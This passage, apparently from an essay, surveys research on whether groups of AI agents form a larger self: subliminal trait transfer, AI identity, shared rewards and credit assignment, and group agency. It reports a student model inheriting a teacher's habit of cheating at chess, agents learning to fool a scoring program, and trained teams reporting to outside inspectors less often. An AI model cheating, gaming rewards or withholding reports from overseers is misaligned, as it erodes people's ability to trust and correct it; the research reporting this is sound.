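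Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the corresponding change in real models. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state. Training on the teacher's number lists gave the student a closely aligned vector, and undoing the student's change in that direction removed over half of the trait. The vector worked best on text from its own model, and adding it made that model worse at predicting another model's number lists.

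The numbers change the preferences of a copy of the same model but not those of a different model. Like a KV cache, and unlike a calcium ion, the signal has an effect that depends on how the receiver is built. Nothing marks the preference as the teacher's, either. The student names the cat as its own favourite, though its training data never mentioned the teacher's preference.

But "only kin" turned out to be too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied how much the teacher and student had in common, using two families of small open models. The table shows the share of runs in which the student was more likely to name the animal than every comparison student trained on ordinary numbers. It also shows the median increase in that probability across those runs, in percentage points.

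| What teacher and student shared | Pythia: share of runs | Pythia: median increase | OLMo: share of runs | OLMo: median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

"Training data" means the order of the data for Pythia and the collection of texts for OLMo. Copies of the same model were by far the best readers in both families. Among the other models, sharing starting weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. Copies of one model had no consistent advantage when the student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, which carry more information than the chosen words. How much kinship affects the strength of the signal therefore depends on the training method.

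Part of the signal is also fairly crude, since it lies in how often each number comes first in the teacher's lists. When Tang and colleagues replaced the lists with numbers drawn at random with those same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent remained in four OLMo models.

Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect fragile. In their experiments it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, although Tang and colleagues did pass on a trait that way, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. The student that mentioned wolves half the time did so in only 12.9 percent of answers without the standard instruction used in its training. A binding mechanism that fails when someone changes the opening instruction would be unreliable.

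Traits passed between models this way can be more serious than a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student only on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. Another student, trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at computer chess, tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, up from 10.9 percent before training. Agents that train on one another's output could acquire dispositions that nobody wrote into the data, which would make the population more alike without giving it a goal of its own.

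### The weights, the conversation or the character

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what to count as one individual. Kulveit considers the conversation, the model with all its copies, a family of successive models, a character that the weights support, and a loose collective of all similar AI systems. The same weights can produce a polite assistant and a devious one, and further training could probably recreate a character in a different model. Kulveit concludes that no single answer suits every purpose.

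Chalmers (2025) argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the thing a user talks to is neither the weights nor the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out his reasons in *Where is the Mind?*. A model in the abstract does not change during a conversation, while the thing a user talks to does, and one model behaves too differently across contexts to have a single coherent set of beliefs and desires. He rejects the hardware because a data centre in New York may process one message and another in Texas the next, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

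Chalmers therefore looks for something virtual. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* gives the example of an online shopping cart, which persists and responds to its owner although no single machine contains it. Similarly, a virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation. Some services switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the last.

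Jonathan Birch thinks even this unites too much. He argues that only a transcript and similar weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that the lasting partner in the conversation is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the KV cache connects the steps far more richly than a transcript could. In one Llama model with 70 billion weights, the step after the first 100 tokens can draw on 64,000 separate streams from earlier positions (8 per layer across 80 layers for each token). They conclude that the virtual instance is a better candidate than the thread because changing the model breaks these streams.

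A third group focuses on the character. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against Birch that a character could have a mind that continues through a conversation even when several models produce it. Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously, because researchers have found directions in a model's internal states that correspond to them. One of their proposals counts each stretch of a conversation with a stable persona as an individual, and another groups all the stretches in which one model has the same persona. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) objects that the ordinary idea of an AI surely does not include regions of a model's internal states.

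Asking a model whether it is one copy or all of them is unlikely to settle the question. The post *The Artificial Self* argues that a model's picture of itself affects its behaviour. Its experiments used instructions describing six boundaries for the self, including the weights, the single instance and the collective of all instances. A reply, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, repeated one experiment with self-contradictory descriptions and found that these could be stable too. A model that consistently calls itself one of many copies, or all of them, may do so only because of how it was trained and instructed.

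These positions answer different questions. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article, is about identifying which AI caused a harm, which may require tracing an agent through copies and mergers. If a self is whatever pursues a goal, what counts as the self depends on where the goal is. An instruction to book a flight exists in one context, so the agent pursuing it is the running instance or the thread. A tendency to be honest is in the weights, so every copy has all of it. The weights might explain why a thousand agents have the same goal, but they don't give the group an additional goal.

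### Two copies with opposed tasks

One way to test whether the weights make a single self is to set two copies against each other. Suppose one copy must sell a car for as much as possible, and for at least 6,000 dollars, while the other must buy it as cheaply as possible, and for at most 10,000. Each knows only its own limit. If the weights were one self that cared about both tasks, the price would hardly matter to it, and the copies could tell each other their limits. If each copy hides its limit and pushes for a better price, the goals belong to the separate instances.

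Copies of one model can compete in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with one neural network guiding both sides' moves and each side trying to win. Training on these games updated the shared weights, so both sides learned from their pooled experience, but they still competed in the next game.

An experiment suggested by Kulveit seems to point the other way, but it fits agents that share a context much better than agents that share only weights. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is very hard to produce, because whatever controls each hand knows too much about what the other is about to do, and the result tends to be a staged performance. The hands share a brain that receives both plans while they move, and two copies with separate contexts have no such access to each other's plans.

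A reader's comment on *The Pando Problem* suggests a more relevant case, that of people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. They still behave largely as one person, perhaps because the two halves spent years learning to work together. Models trained as a team might likewise keep cooperating after being given opposed tasks. This is speculative, but the car sale could test it if each copy also bargained with a different, equally skilled model. If copies disclosed their limits more readily to each other than to the other model, shared weights or training would have made a difference. If they were equally generous to both, that would suggest only that the model is a soft negotiator.

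Competing parts can still form some kinds of larger self. The biceps and triceps pull the forearm in opposite directions, but both serve the same arm. AlphaZero played both sides of its training games, and training on those games made the network stronger. In each case, the opposition was useful because a loop used the results of both sides. The nervous system provides that loop for the muscles, and the training program provided it for the network. Two frozen copies haggling over a car have the same weights but no such loop, so if they compete in earnest, sharing weights has not made them one self.

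## Shared rewards

Two copies that haggle over a car compete because each has instructions to get the better price. A developer could instead train agents to raise a common score. Let u_i be the result for agent i alone, meaning its gains minus its costs. A training program can then reward agent i with:

r_i = u_i + s · (sum of u_j for every other agent j)

When s = 0, reward is individual, and each agent learns only from its own result. When s = 1, reward is fully shared, and every agent receives the group's total. When s is between 0 and 1, reward is partly shared, so an agent's reward includes the others' results but gives them less weight than its own.

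Reward shapes an agent during training, but the goal it pursues afterwards may be different. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) distinguishes an agent's reward, which depends on the state of the system at one moment, from its ultimate goal, which can depend on the system's whole history. The gap is wider with language models because nobody writes down the goal that results from training. Agents can earn the same high team score by learning to help their teammates, to obey whoever assigns the work, or to fool the scoring program.

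### The larger self in numbers

Suppose one of five agents can take an action that reduces its own reward by 3 and produces 10, which the group splits equally. The agent's share is 2, so with individual reward it would lose 1 overall and does not act. The other four would have gained 8 in total. By the formula above, the action is worth −1 + 8s to the agent, so it becomes worthwhile once s is above one eighth. With fully shared reward (s = 1), it is worth 7.

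The agent always does whatever raises its own reward. Doctor and colleagues similarly claim that joined cells cooperate because the self has grown, not because they have become less selfish.

But in the example, a programmer enlarged the "self" by changing which results to add up, and could just as easily have added the results of agents that never meet. The programmer can also give out more reward than an act produces. All five agents receive 7 points, or 35 in total, for an act that produced a net gain of 7. A programmer can create points without limit, but a company can't pay its whole profit to every employee, and real cells have to divide a limited supply of energy, unlike the simulated ones that gained energy when their stripe did well.

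### Two meeting places

Suppose two agents each go to one of two places, and each gets 1 point if they meet and nothing otherwise. They want the same thing, but if they can't communicate and nothing distinguishes the places, each can only guess, and they meet half the time. Raising the reward to a million points would not help, but one message naming a place would let them meet every time.

Agents can also coordinate without the message, through shared weights or a shared history. If the places have names, two copies of one model may both choose the more famous one, and agents that train together can settle on a habit such as always going north. The reward gives them a reason to agree but doesn't indicate which option to choose.

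### Working out who earned the reward

An agent also learns little about its own actions from a shared reward. This is the credit assignment problem, which the simulated cells faced when their energy depended on distant cells. Suppose N agents each add an independent random amount to the team's score, all with the same variance v. The score then has variance N·v, and each agent accounts for 1/N of it, which is 10 percent in a team of ten and 0.1 percent in a team of a thousand. In the larger team, the score can fall because of the other 999 agents even when one agent acts very well.

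Shared reward therefore gives each agent "every other agent's luck", as *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) puts it. The paper also estimated what removing an agent would change. For one role in its teams of language models, this estimate had 0.41 times as much noise as the shared reward in teams of three, 0.15 times in teams of six and 0.09 times in teams of nine. A less noisy signal did not improve training in the teams of three, where all four of the paper's predictions about training failed. In teams of nine, agents trained on a less noisy signal learned faster than those trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

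Some agents stop contributing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, called this the "lazy agent" problem. Typically, one agent learns something useful first. When the second tries something new, it gets in the way and lowers the team's score, so training teaches the second agent to do nothing. The shared reward gives the lazy agent the right incentive, but it hasn't learned how to help. It gains nothing at its partner's expense, so it isn't cheating in the sense of the prisoner's dilemma.

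Language models have the same problem. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes agents that contribute little and rely on the others. The remedies it reviews include measuring an agent's influence, for example by blocking the other agents' attention to what it wrote and checking how much their next steps change.

### Difference rewards

An older remedy pays each agent for the difference it made:

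D_i = G(what happened) − G(what would have happened had agent i done otherwise)

The difference reward D_i is the team's score, G, minus the score the team would have had if agent i had taken a fixed alternative, such as doing nothing. Suppose the other agents' work adds 100 to the total in the five-agent example. With a fully shared reward, the agent gets 107 if it acts and 100 if it doesn't. With a difference reward, it gets 7 or 0. The subtracted score does not depend on what the agent actually did, so any choice that raises D_i raises G by the same amount. The agent is still rewarded for helping the group, but much of the effect of the other agents' luck cancels out of its reward.

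David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and colleagues developed this idea in the late 1990s and tested it on a problem about a crowded bar, which they describe in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. Each of 168 agents chooses one of seven nights to go out. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group, which is highest at six visitors. The group does best when six nights get six visitors each and the remaining 132 agents all choose the seventh night, which is then worth almost nothing. The total is about 13.2, compared with 3.1 if the agents spread out evenly, with 24 on each night.

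Some agents have to attend the crowded night, and the reward determines whether any will. The table uses the formula to show what one of the 132 agents on that night would receive if it stayed or moved to a night with six visitors.

| Reward | If it stays | If it moves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of its own night's value | 0.00 | 0.31 | Move |
| Whole group's total | 13.24 | 13.22 | Stay |
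| Difference reward | 0.00 | −0.03 | Stay |

In the experiments, agents that received an equal share did very badly, and the group's results got worse over time. Agents that received the group's total and agents that received difference rewards both eventually found the best arrangement. But when only one night had any value, agents with the group's total took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long as agents with difference rewards.

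One weakness of the method is that it requires estimating what would have happened in a case that never occurred. This is manageable for small robots. *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024) made the estimate by simulating the robots' motion over a single action, and its robots learned faster and ended up performing better than robots trained on a team reward. The estimate is harder for language models, because their later messages depend on everything that came before. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent, keeps the others fixed, and subtracts the resulting reward from the one the full team earned.

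The other weakness is that backups get no credit. If two agents both find the answer, removing either one doesn't change the result, so both get zero. A team trained on this signal alone might stop checking its own work.

### Value decomposition

Sunehag and colleagues had the training program learn how to divide the credit. The program estimates Q, the total reward the team can expect after a set of actions, as a sum with one term for each agent:

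Q(o_1, …, o_N, a_1, …, a_N) = Q_1(o_1, a_1) + … + Q_N(o_N, a_N)

Here o_i is what agent i observes and a_i is what it does. Suppose a team of two earns 5 when both agents search, 3 when only the first does, 2 when only the second does, and 0 when neither does. A sum fits these four results only if searching adds 3 for the first agent and 2 for the second. The program can therefore calculate each agent's contribution, although it received only the team's score. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) points out that each agent can then choose the action with the highest value in its own term, and the team's choice will be the best overall.

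This works only if the agents' contributions add up, and in the meeting-place example they don't. If the places are A and B, the sum is right when the agents meet only if Q_1(A) + Q_2(A) and Q_1(B) + Q_2(B) both equal 1, so the four terms must total 2. The sum is right when they miss each other only if Q_1(A) + Q_2(B) and Q_1(B) + Q_2(A) both equal 0, so the same four terms must total 0, which no set of numbers can satisfy along with the first condition. *COSAC* (2026) uses a similar game, in which two agents with four actions each earn 1 point if they both choose odd or both choose even numbers and lose 1 otherwise. The paper adds a term for every pair of actions, which helps with two agents, but the number of terms grows quickly in a larger team.

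A plain team reward doesn't show which agent earned it, which slows learning and leaves some agents lazy. Both remedies fix this by restoring the record of who did what, whereas Levin thinks erasing that record helps cells merge. The agents still work for the group's total reward, so a common goal doesn't require losing track of who did what.

### Kimi K2.5 and its untrained subagents

The Chinese company Moonshot AI avoided the credit assignment problem by training only the orchestrator in a team of agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes this "Agent Swarm", in which the orchestrator splits up a task and creates subagents to work on the parts at the same time. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model. Moonshot's reason is that whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did.

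The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ1 · (creating subagents) + λ2 · (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

Moonshot added the first part because the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. It added the second because the orchestrator could then earn reward by creating subagents with nothing useful to do. λ1 and λ2 shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

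On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, the swarm scored 78.4 percent and a single agent 60.6. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0 against 72.7 and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. Memory accounts for part of the BrowseComp gap, since a single agent that discarded old material when its context filled up scored 74.9, 3.5 points below the swarm. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial case of its kind, but says the public material isn't enough to reproduce the training.

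Agent Swarm is a poor example of shared reward because the subagents get no reward. The orchestrator's training treats their reports like search results. If training has given any part of the system the group's goal, it is the orchestrator, so the swarm is more like one agent with many tools.

### Teams that train together

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained the whole team. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, and all the agents share one set of weights with 120 billion parameters. After each attempt, the program adds up the rewards that all the agents collected and compares the sum with other attempts at the same task. It then reinforces or discourages everything the team wrote by the same amount, without estimating how much each agent helped. It also applies a few penalties, including one for hiring too few specialists.

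Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. After training, a team with eight hires beat the same model working alone by an average of 3.6 points, and on a set of hard mathematical proofs the team scored 39.0 percent while the lone model scored 23.8. But the team also wrote far more text, and a single agent made to write as much recovered about four fifths of the team's advantage. Eight agents that never communicated, with a ninth run to choose the best answer, came within a point of the team on average. The team had a clearer advantage in speed, finishing in about a third of the time taken by the single agent that wrote as much.

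The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate also rose, from 10 percent to nearly 60 percent. One would expect this from the five-agent example, but a comparison with a model trained the same way on individual rewards would better show whether shared rewards caused the increase.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, made that comparison with much smaller models. They trained teams of four identical agents with no leader or roles. In one task, each agent receives a private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the full sorted list. The reward is:

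R = S · (1 − 0.25 · share of the team's text allowance used)

S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875. The program runs eight teams on each problem and measures how many standard deviations each team's reward is from the group's average. If four teams earn 0.875 and the other four earn 0, every word from a successful team gets +1 and every word from a failed team gets −1, including the words of agents that made no difference.

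Even with this crude signal, teams with the shared reward succeeded 93 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for teams in which each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list. Both kinds of team could send the same messages. An agent's own number helped only its teammates, so agents with individual rewards learned to wait for their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. Teams that trained by imitating successful teams succeeded 35 percent of the time.

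In a second task, the agents searched a maze of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. Individual reward worked about as well as shared reward, because each agent could use its teammates' reports to earn its own reward. When Jha and colleagues kept the shared reward but removed the messages, success fell by 19 percentage points. The silent agents still shared weights and a reward, but they lacked the information they needed to split up. They tended to try the first door on the list, so they searched the same rooms and did much worse when the exit was behind the third door.

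These experiments are good evidence that a shared reward can make agents share what they would otherwise keep to themselves. The gap between 93 and 13 percent is very large, and the agents' messages changed as expected given their incentives. However, the experiments cover two tasks, with one training run per condition, and the number-sharing teams struggled once they had sixteen members.

Other researchers reward individual contributions more precisely. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) separately scores the facts an agent shares, the questions it asks and its private answer, and applies each score only to the words responsible for it. According to *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), when agents with different roles share one set of weights, training averages what it learns from each role, even where the roles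 conflict, and the agents end up behaving identically. Its method keeps the shared weights fixed and trains a small addition for each agent.

### What the training leaves behind

If a team reward gave agents a lasting larger self, we might expect them to cooperate in groups and games they had not trained on. Zarov and colleagues tested this at several points during training. In a public goods game, players can keep their tokens or put them into a pool that benefits everyone. The average contribution was about half the tokens at step 50, rose to 81 percent at step 100, fell to 31 percent at step 150, and ended at about half. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent.

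In another game, eight players could each take a safe payoff or try for a larger one that required six of them to cooperate. The share that tried to cooperate fell from 98 to 56 percent during training. The agents increasingly reasoned that the others might not join in, the same uncertainty as in the meeting-place example. They did not talk more about their own interests.

So 200 steps of team reward did not teach the model to treat any group it joined as itself. However, these games give each player its own payoff, and the model's loyalty may be to its own organisation. Some of the safety tests are compatible with that. In a scenario where agents could take control away from a human committee, none did, but they reported to outsiders less often as training went on. Every run at step 50 included a report to an independent inspector, while at most 7 percent did from step 100 onward. Zarov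 and colleagues suggest that this happened because nothing in training rewarded such reports, though they did not test that explanation. Reports of a doctored safety document also fell but later recovered.

Even if training with a team reward works perfectly, it expands each member's goal to match the group's without creating a goal that belongs only to the group. In the number-sharing task, each agent learns to get the complete list submitted, no matter which agent submits it, and its instructions also describe that objective.

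### Reward and stress

Reward and stress both measure how well things are going, but they arrive at different times. In these training programs, the reward comes from outside after the attempt is over. It changes the weights that later copies will use but does nothing for the agents that earned it. Stress is a running measure of error that cells pass to one another while there is still time to correct it. Shreesha and Levin define what an agent cares about by how far away an event can be and still stress the agent into acting. A reward that comes after an attempt can't stress agents into acting on that attempt.

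Goals and rewards also come in a different order in animals and AI agents. Levin wrote in 2019 that an agent's goals determine what counts as a reward for it. Food rewards a hungry rat because the rat already works to stay fed. In AI training, the developer chooses the reward first, and whatever goal the agent ends up with results from training on that reward.

Trained teams can still use messages to create something like stress. In one of Zarov and colleagues' runs, the lead engineer of a team writing a chess program told the CEO that 1,150 of 1,270 tests were passing. This message showed how far the whole team was from its target while the others could still act on it. But the lead engineer had to decide to send it, and it divided most of the remaining failures among three named teammates, so everyone who read it could tell which errors were their own.

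## How to tell a larger self from a well-coordinated group

A team whose members share test results and divide up the failures is well coordinated, but so is a good orchestra, which few people would call an individual. Evolutionary biologists test for individuality by asking how far natural selection has shaped the parts to work together. Philosophers of group agency ask whether a group can hold opinions that its members do not, and Levin asks how large a system's goals are. The same team of AI agents can pass some of these tests and fail others.

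### Cooperation, conflict and selection

*Problems of multi-species organisms* (Queller and Strassmann, 2016) defines an organism as a unit whose parts cooperate a great deal and have very little conflict. By this definition, a fish and the parasitic crustacean *Cymothoa exigua* are not one organism. The parasite destroys the fish's tongue and attaches itself to the stump, where it seems to serve as a replacement, but it can also stunt the fish's growth, damage its tissue and make it anaemic. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, do qualify as part of the same organism as the cell, although they descend from a different species. Usually only one parent passes them on, which limits competition between different lines of mitochondria.

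On this view, parts can be connected without forming a larger self. A malaria parasite and its host affect each other in many ways, but they don't form a larger self because each has evolved to thwart the other. A brain tumour and the astrocytes it exploits through gap junctions would not form one either, for the same reason.

Relatedness makes it easier for cooperation to evolve, for example among the cells of a body. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that this explains why cells in a clone probably had no serious conflict when multicellular life began, whereas insect families had conflicts from the start, such as over who replaces the queen. But Queller and Strassmann's definition of an organism does not include relatedness. Their earlier paper, *Beyond society* (2009), lists relatedness and physical contact between the parts among the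 traits an organism can do without.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith instead asks what kinds of things can take part in natural selection. His "Darwinian individuals" have to vary, reproduce and pass on their differences, which they can do to different degrees. When cells evolve into a body, they lose the ability to reproduce independently and the body gains it. *Contextual organismality* describes a stricter test, under which a group is an organism only once selection between groups has abolished selection within them.

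Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022) point out in *Design for an Individual* that selection on the whole can't explain how parts first came to form a new individual, because it can act only once the whole exists. They argue that relatedness doesn't explain this either, because it predicts who will cooperate once we know who interacts with whom, but not how that pattern of interaction arose. Relatedness also can't explain unions of unrelated parts, such as a cell and its mitochondria.

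### Opinions that belong to the group

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit look for beliefs and aims that a group holds in its own right. Suppose three AI agents have to decide whether to switch a website to its backup server. Switching makes sense only if the main server is failing and the backup is up to date.

| | Main server failing? | Backup up to date? | Switch? |
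|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for switching and rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that treats all members and all questions alike can rule out such contradictions. The group can avoid this contradiction by voting only on the two reasons and deriving the decision from them. It then switches to the backup, although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

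That decision belongs to the group in the sense that nobody could find it by polling the members on whether to switch. Anyone who knew the voting rule and all of the members' opinions could still work it out. List and Pettit count a group as an agent if it forms beliefs and aims in this way and acts on them fairly consistently.

### One team, several verdicts

A library might use eight copies of one model to keep its catalogue accurate for a year. Each copy runs for about an hour before a fresh one replaces it, and all of them read from and write to a shared notebook.

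The team of copies easily passes Queller and Strassmann's test. The test is hard for living things to pass because the parts of an organism could have evolved to exploit one another. The copies have nothing to gain from cheating, so their lack of conflict may be weaker evidence that they form a larger self.

If selection must act on a larger self as a whole, a team of AI agents doesn't qualify, because teams don't reproduce. The model is a better candidate for a Darwinian individual, because developers copy and revise its weights. Relatedness also explains less about cooperation among agents than among animals. A gene that makes a bee help her sisters can spread because the sisters carry it too, but a model's frozen weights don't become more common when one copy helps another.

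For List and Pettit, the notebook might give the team opinions of its own if the team uses it to derive decisions from votes, but not if it only logs finished work.

No copy in the team lasts more than an hour, but each new copy reads the whole assignment and so holds the year-long goal while it runs. If a larger self needs a goal that no member holds, this team isn't one, even though pursuing an aim for a year seems to count in its favour on Levin's scale of goals.

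Small changes to the team alter the verdicts.

| Version of the team | Little conflict? | Selection on the whole? | Group opinions? | Goal that no member holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All copies read a plain log | Yes | No | No | No |
| The notebook derives decisions from votes | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the votes also set goals |
| Each copy reads one page and fits it to the neighbouring pages | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
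| The developer copies whole teams that score well and deletes the rest | Probably | Yes | No | No |

So the tests measure different properties. Shi (2026) similarly argues, in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, that even if a person and the AI they work closely with became an individual in the evolutionary sense, the pair would need further organisation to become a cognitive one. The goal matters most for binding, because a group can get on well, reproduce as a unit and even hold opinions without defending any state of its own.

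### Transfer entropy

Researchers would like to detect binding from a record of what the agents did. One common measure is transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. It measures how much one agent's present state helps to predict another's next state, beyond what the second agent's own present state already reveals:

T(X→Y) = H(Y_next | Y_now) − H(Y_next | Y_now, X_now)

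H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains when you know what is written after the vertical line. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and an event that is certain to happen has none. Suppose agent X picks 0 or 1 at random every minute, and agent Y repeats X's last pick. Y's own last pick doesn't help predict its next one, so the uncertainty is one bit. Knowing X's last pick removes all of that uncertainty, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit. The transfer entropy from Y to X is zero.

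High transfer entropy from X to Y doesn't prove that X influences Y. Suppose a random number appears in the shared notebook each minute, and X copies it at once while Y copies it a minute later. The transfer entropy from X to Y is again one full bit, even though neither agent affects the other. The measure is better supported in Pio-Lopez and colleagues' simulated tissue, because they also turned off the stress signal and saw the tissue fail.

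### Synergy and redundancy

Transfer entropy tracks influence from one member to another. Researchers break down the members' information about an outcome to find out whether some of it is available only from the members taken together.

Suppose two agents each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and the outcome is whether their bits differ. Seeing one bit reveals nothing about the outcome, because the other is equally likely to match it or differ, but seeing both reveals the outcome completely. Information that the pair provides but neither agent provides alone is called synergy, and here it amounts to one full bit. Information that each agent provides on its own is called redundancy when it is the same information. For example, if both agents hold the same random bit and the outcome is its value, seeing either agent's bit reveals the outcome and seeing the other adds nothing.

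Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, write the total as a sum:

I(X1, X2; Y) = redundancy + unique to X1 + unique to X2 + synergy

I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the two agents' states reduces uncertainty about the outcome Y. It is 1 bit in both cases, all of it synergy in the "do they differ" case and all of it redundancy in the "same bit" case.

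Most cases are less clear, because the data give only three equations for these four unknowns. Researchers have to add a definition, and their choice affects the answer. Suppose a plan goes ahead only if two agents both approve it, and each approves half the time at random. Together their votes provide 0.81 bits about the outcome, and each vote alone provides 0.31. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also describe a method that measures how much someone could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either vote, which gives 0.31 bits of synergy.

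Watson and colleagues similarly suggest that parts form a new individual only when the relationships between them compute something that no weighted sum of the parts could, such as whether two bits differ. This condition is stricter than synergy. A rule that both agents must approve has some synergy by either method, but it fails the condition because it only counts approvals and checks whether there are two.

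### Why members should not share everything

If the two agents with random bits tell each other what they hold, each can work out alone whether the bits differ, so the one bit of synergy becomes one bit of redundancy. A shared notebook that everyone reads in full has the same effect, because each reader soon knows everything the team knows together.

Redundancy can be useful because the information survives when a member fails, whereas an outcome that depends on two bits becomes unpredictable as soon as one is missing. But members that share everything and have the same abilities contribute only spare copies. Riedl and Rosas conclude that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundancy. Copies of one model can provide more if their contexts differ, so a team of copies needs private notes or separate roles as well as links.

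Levin's warning about a "homogenous soup" of cells is much the same. His 2022 paper also gives a reason to be careful about merging members into a collective at all. It describes a higher-level self as something that reshapes the options of its parts so that they serve its goals by following their own tendencies. Levin also expects selves to compete across levels. Under this arrangement, the larger self's goals need not be good for its members. For example, a runner can achieve the goal of finishing a marathon while blisters damage skin cells on their feet.

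### Ten agents and one hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of language-model agents. In each round, ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the group's total was too high or too low.

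Agents that think alike do badly in this game. Suppose the target is 137 and all ten agents search by guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. They each guess 25, for a total of 250, and then 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14. The total is 130 when they guess 13 and 140 when they guess 14. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can never reach 137 this way. It needs a split such as seven agents guessing 14 and three guessing 13, with no one to assign the roles.

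Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents got the rules and the advice to guess midpoints. In the persona condition, each agent also got a character, such as a Serbian engineer who loves classical music. In the third condition, the agents had characters and also got instructions to think about what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

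He used several tests. One looks at every pair of agents and asks whether their present guesses together predict the pair's next guesses in a way that neither agent's does alone. Another uses the group's error, V, meaning its total minus the target:

score = I(V_now; V_next) − sum of I(X_k,now; V_next) over all agents k

A positive score means the group's error predicts its own next value better than the individual guesses' separate contributions added together. The score can miss real synergy because it subtracts shared information once for every agent that holds it. If the error predicts itself by 1 bit and ten agents each carry the same 0.3 bits, the score is 1 − 3 = −2 bits.

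Short records produce apparent patterns by chance, so Riedl compared each result with shuffled versions of the same data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round keeps the group's total but destroys any lasting roles. Rearranging short blocks of rounds preserves which agent made each guess but breaks up longer patterns. He also simulated naive agents that all guess midpoints.

### What the groups showed

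On the score based on the group's error, only about 3.5 percent of groups individually passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. Pooling all 600 groups gave an extremely significant result. Both can be true if many groups lean slightly in the same direction, but then the evidence shows a weak average tendency and doesn't identify particular groups as collectives.

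The pair test gave clearer results, though they varied with the method. The middle rows of the table come from a repeat of the test that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona, thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Synergy with three levels, after removing trends over time | Yes | Yes | No |
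| Synergy with three levels, compared with naive agents | No | No | Yes |
| Three agents together predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |

Riedl concludes that instructions to think about others turn a collection of agents into an integrated, goal-directed unit. The last row partly supports this, since the behaviour of agents given these instructions contained much more information about where the group was heading. These agents also settled into more distinct roles. But three agents predicted the error no better than the best pair among them, and Riedl describes the groups' behaviour as stable but redundant. The evidence that these groups had more synergy is weak, because the middle rows contradict each other. Riedl considers the comparison with naive agents the stricter one and attributes the other result to sparse data. He may be right, but one experiment can't settle it.

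More integration didn't clearly help the groups win. GPT-4.1 groups succeeded about equally often in all three conditions. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona, thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
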